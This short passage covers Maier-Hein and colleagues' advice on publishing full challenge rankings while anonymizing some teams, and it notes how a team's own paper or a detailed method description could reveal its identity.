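Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend publishing the full ranking and anonymizing some teams if necessary. A row labelled "Team 17" can keep its scores, its predictions and a short description of its method, so readers can still do every calculation. The team stays anonymous only if it does not publish its score in a paper, and a very detailed description of the method could also identify it.
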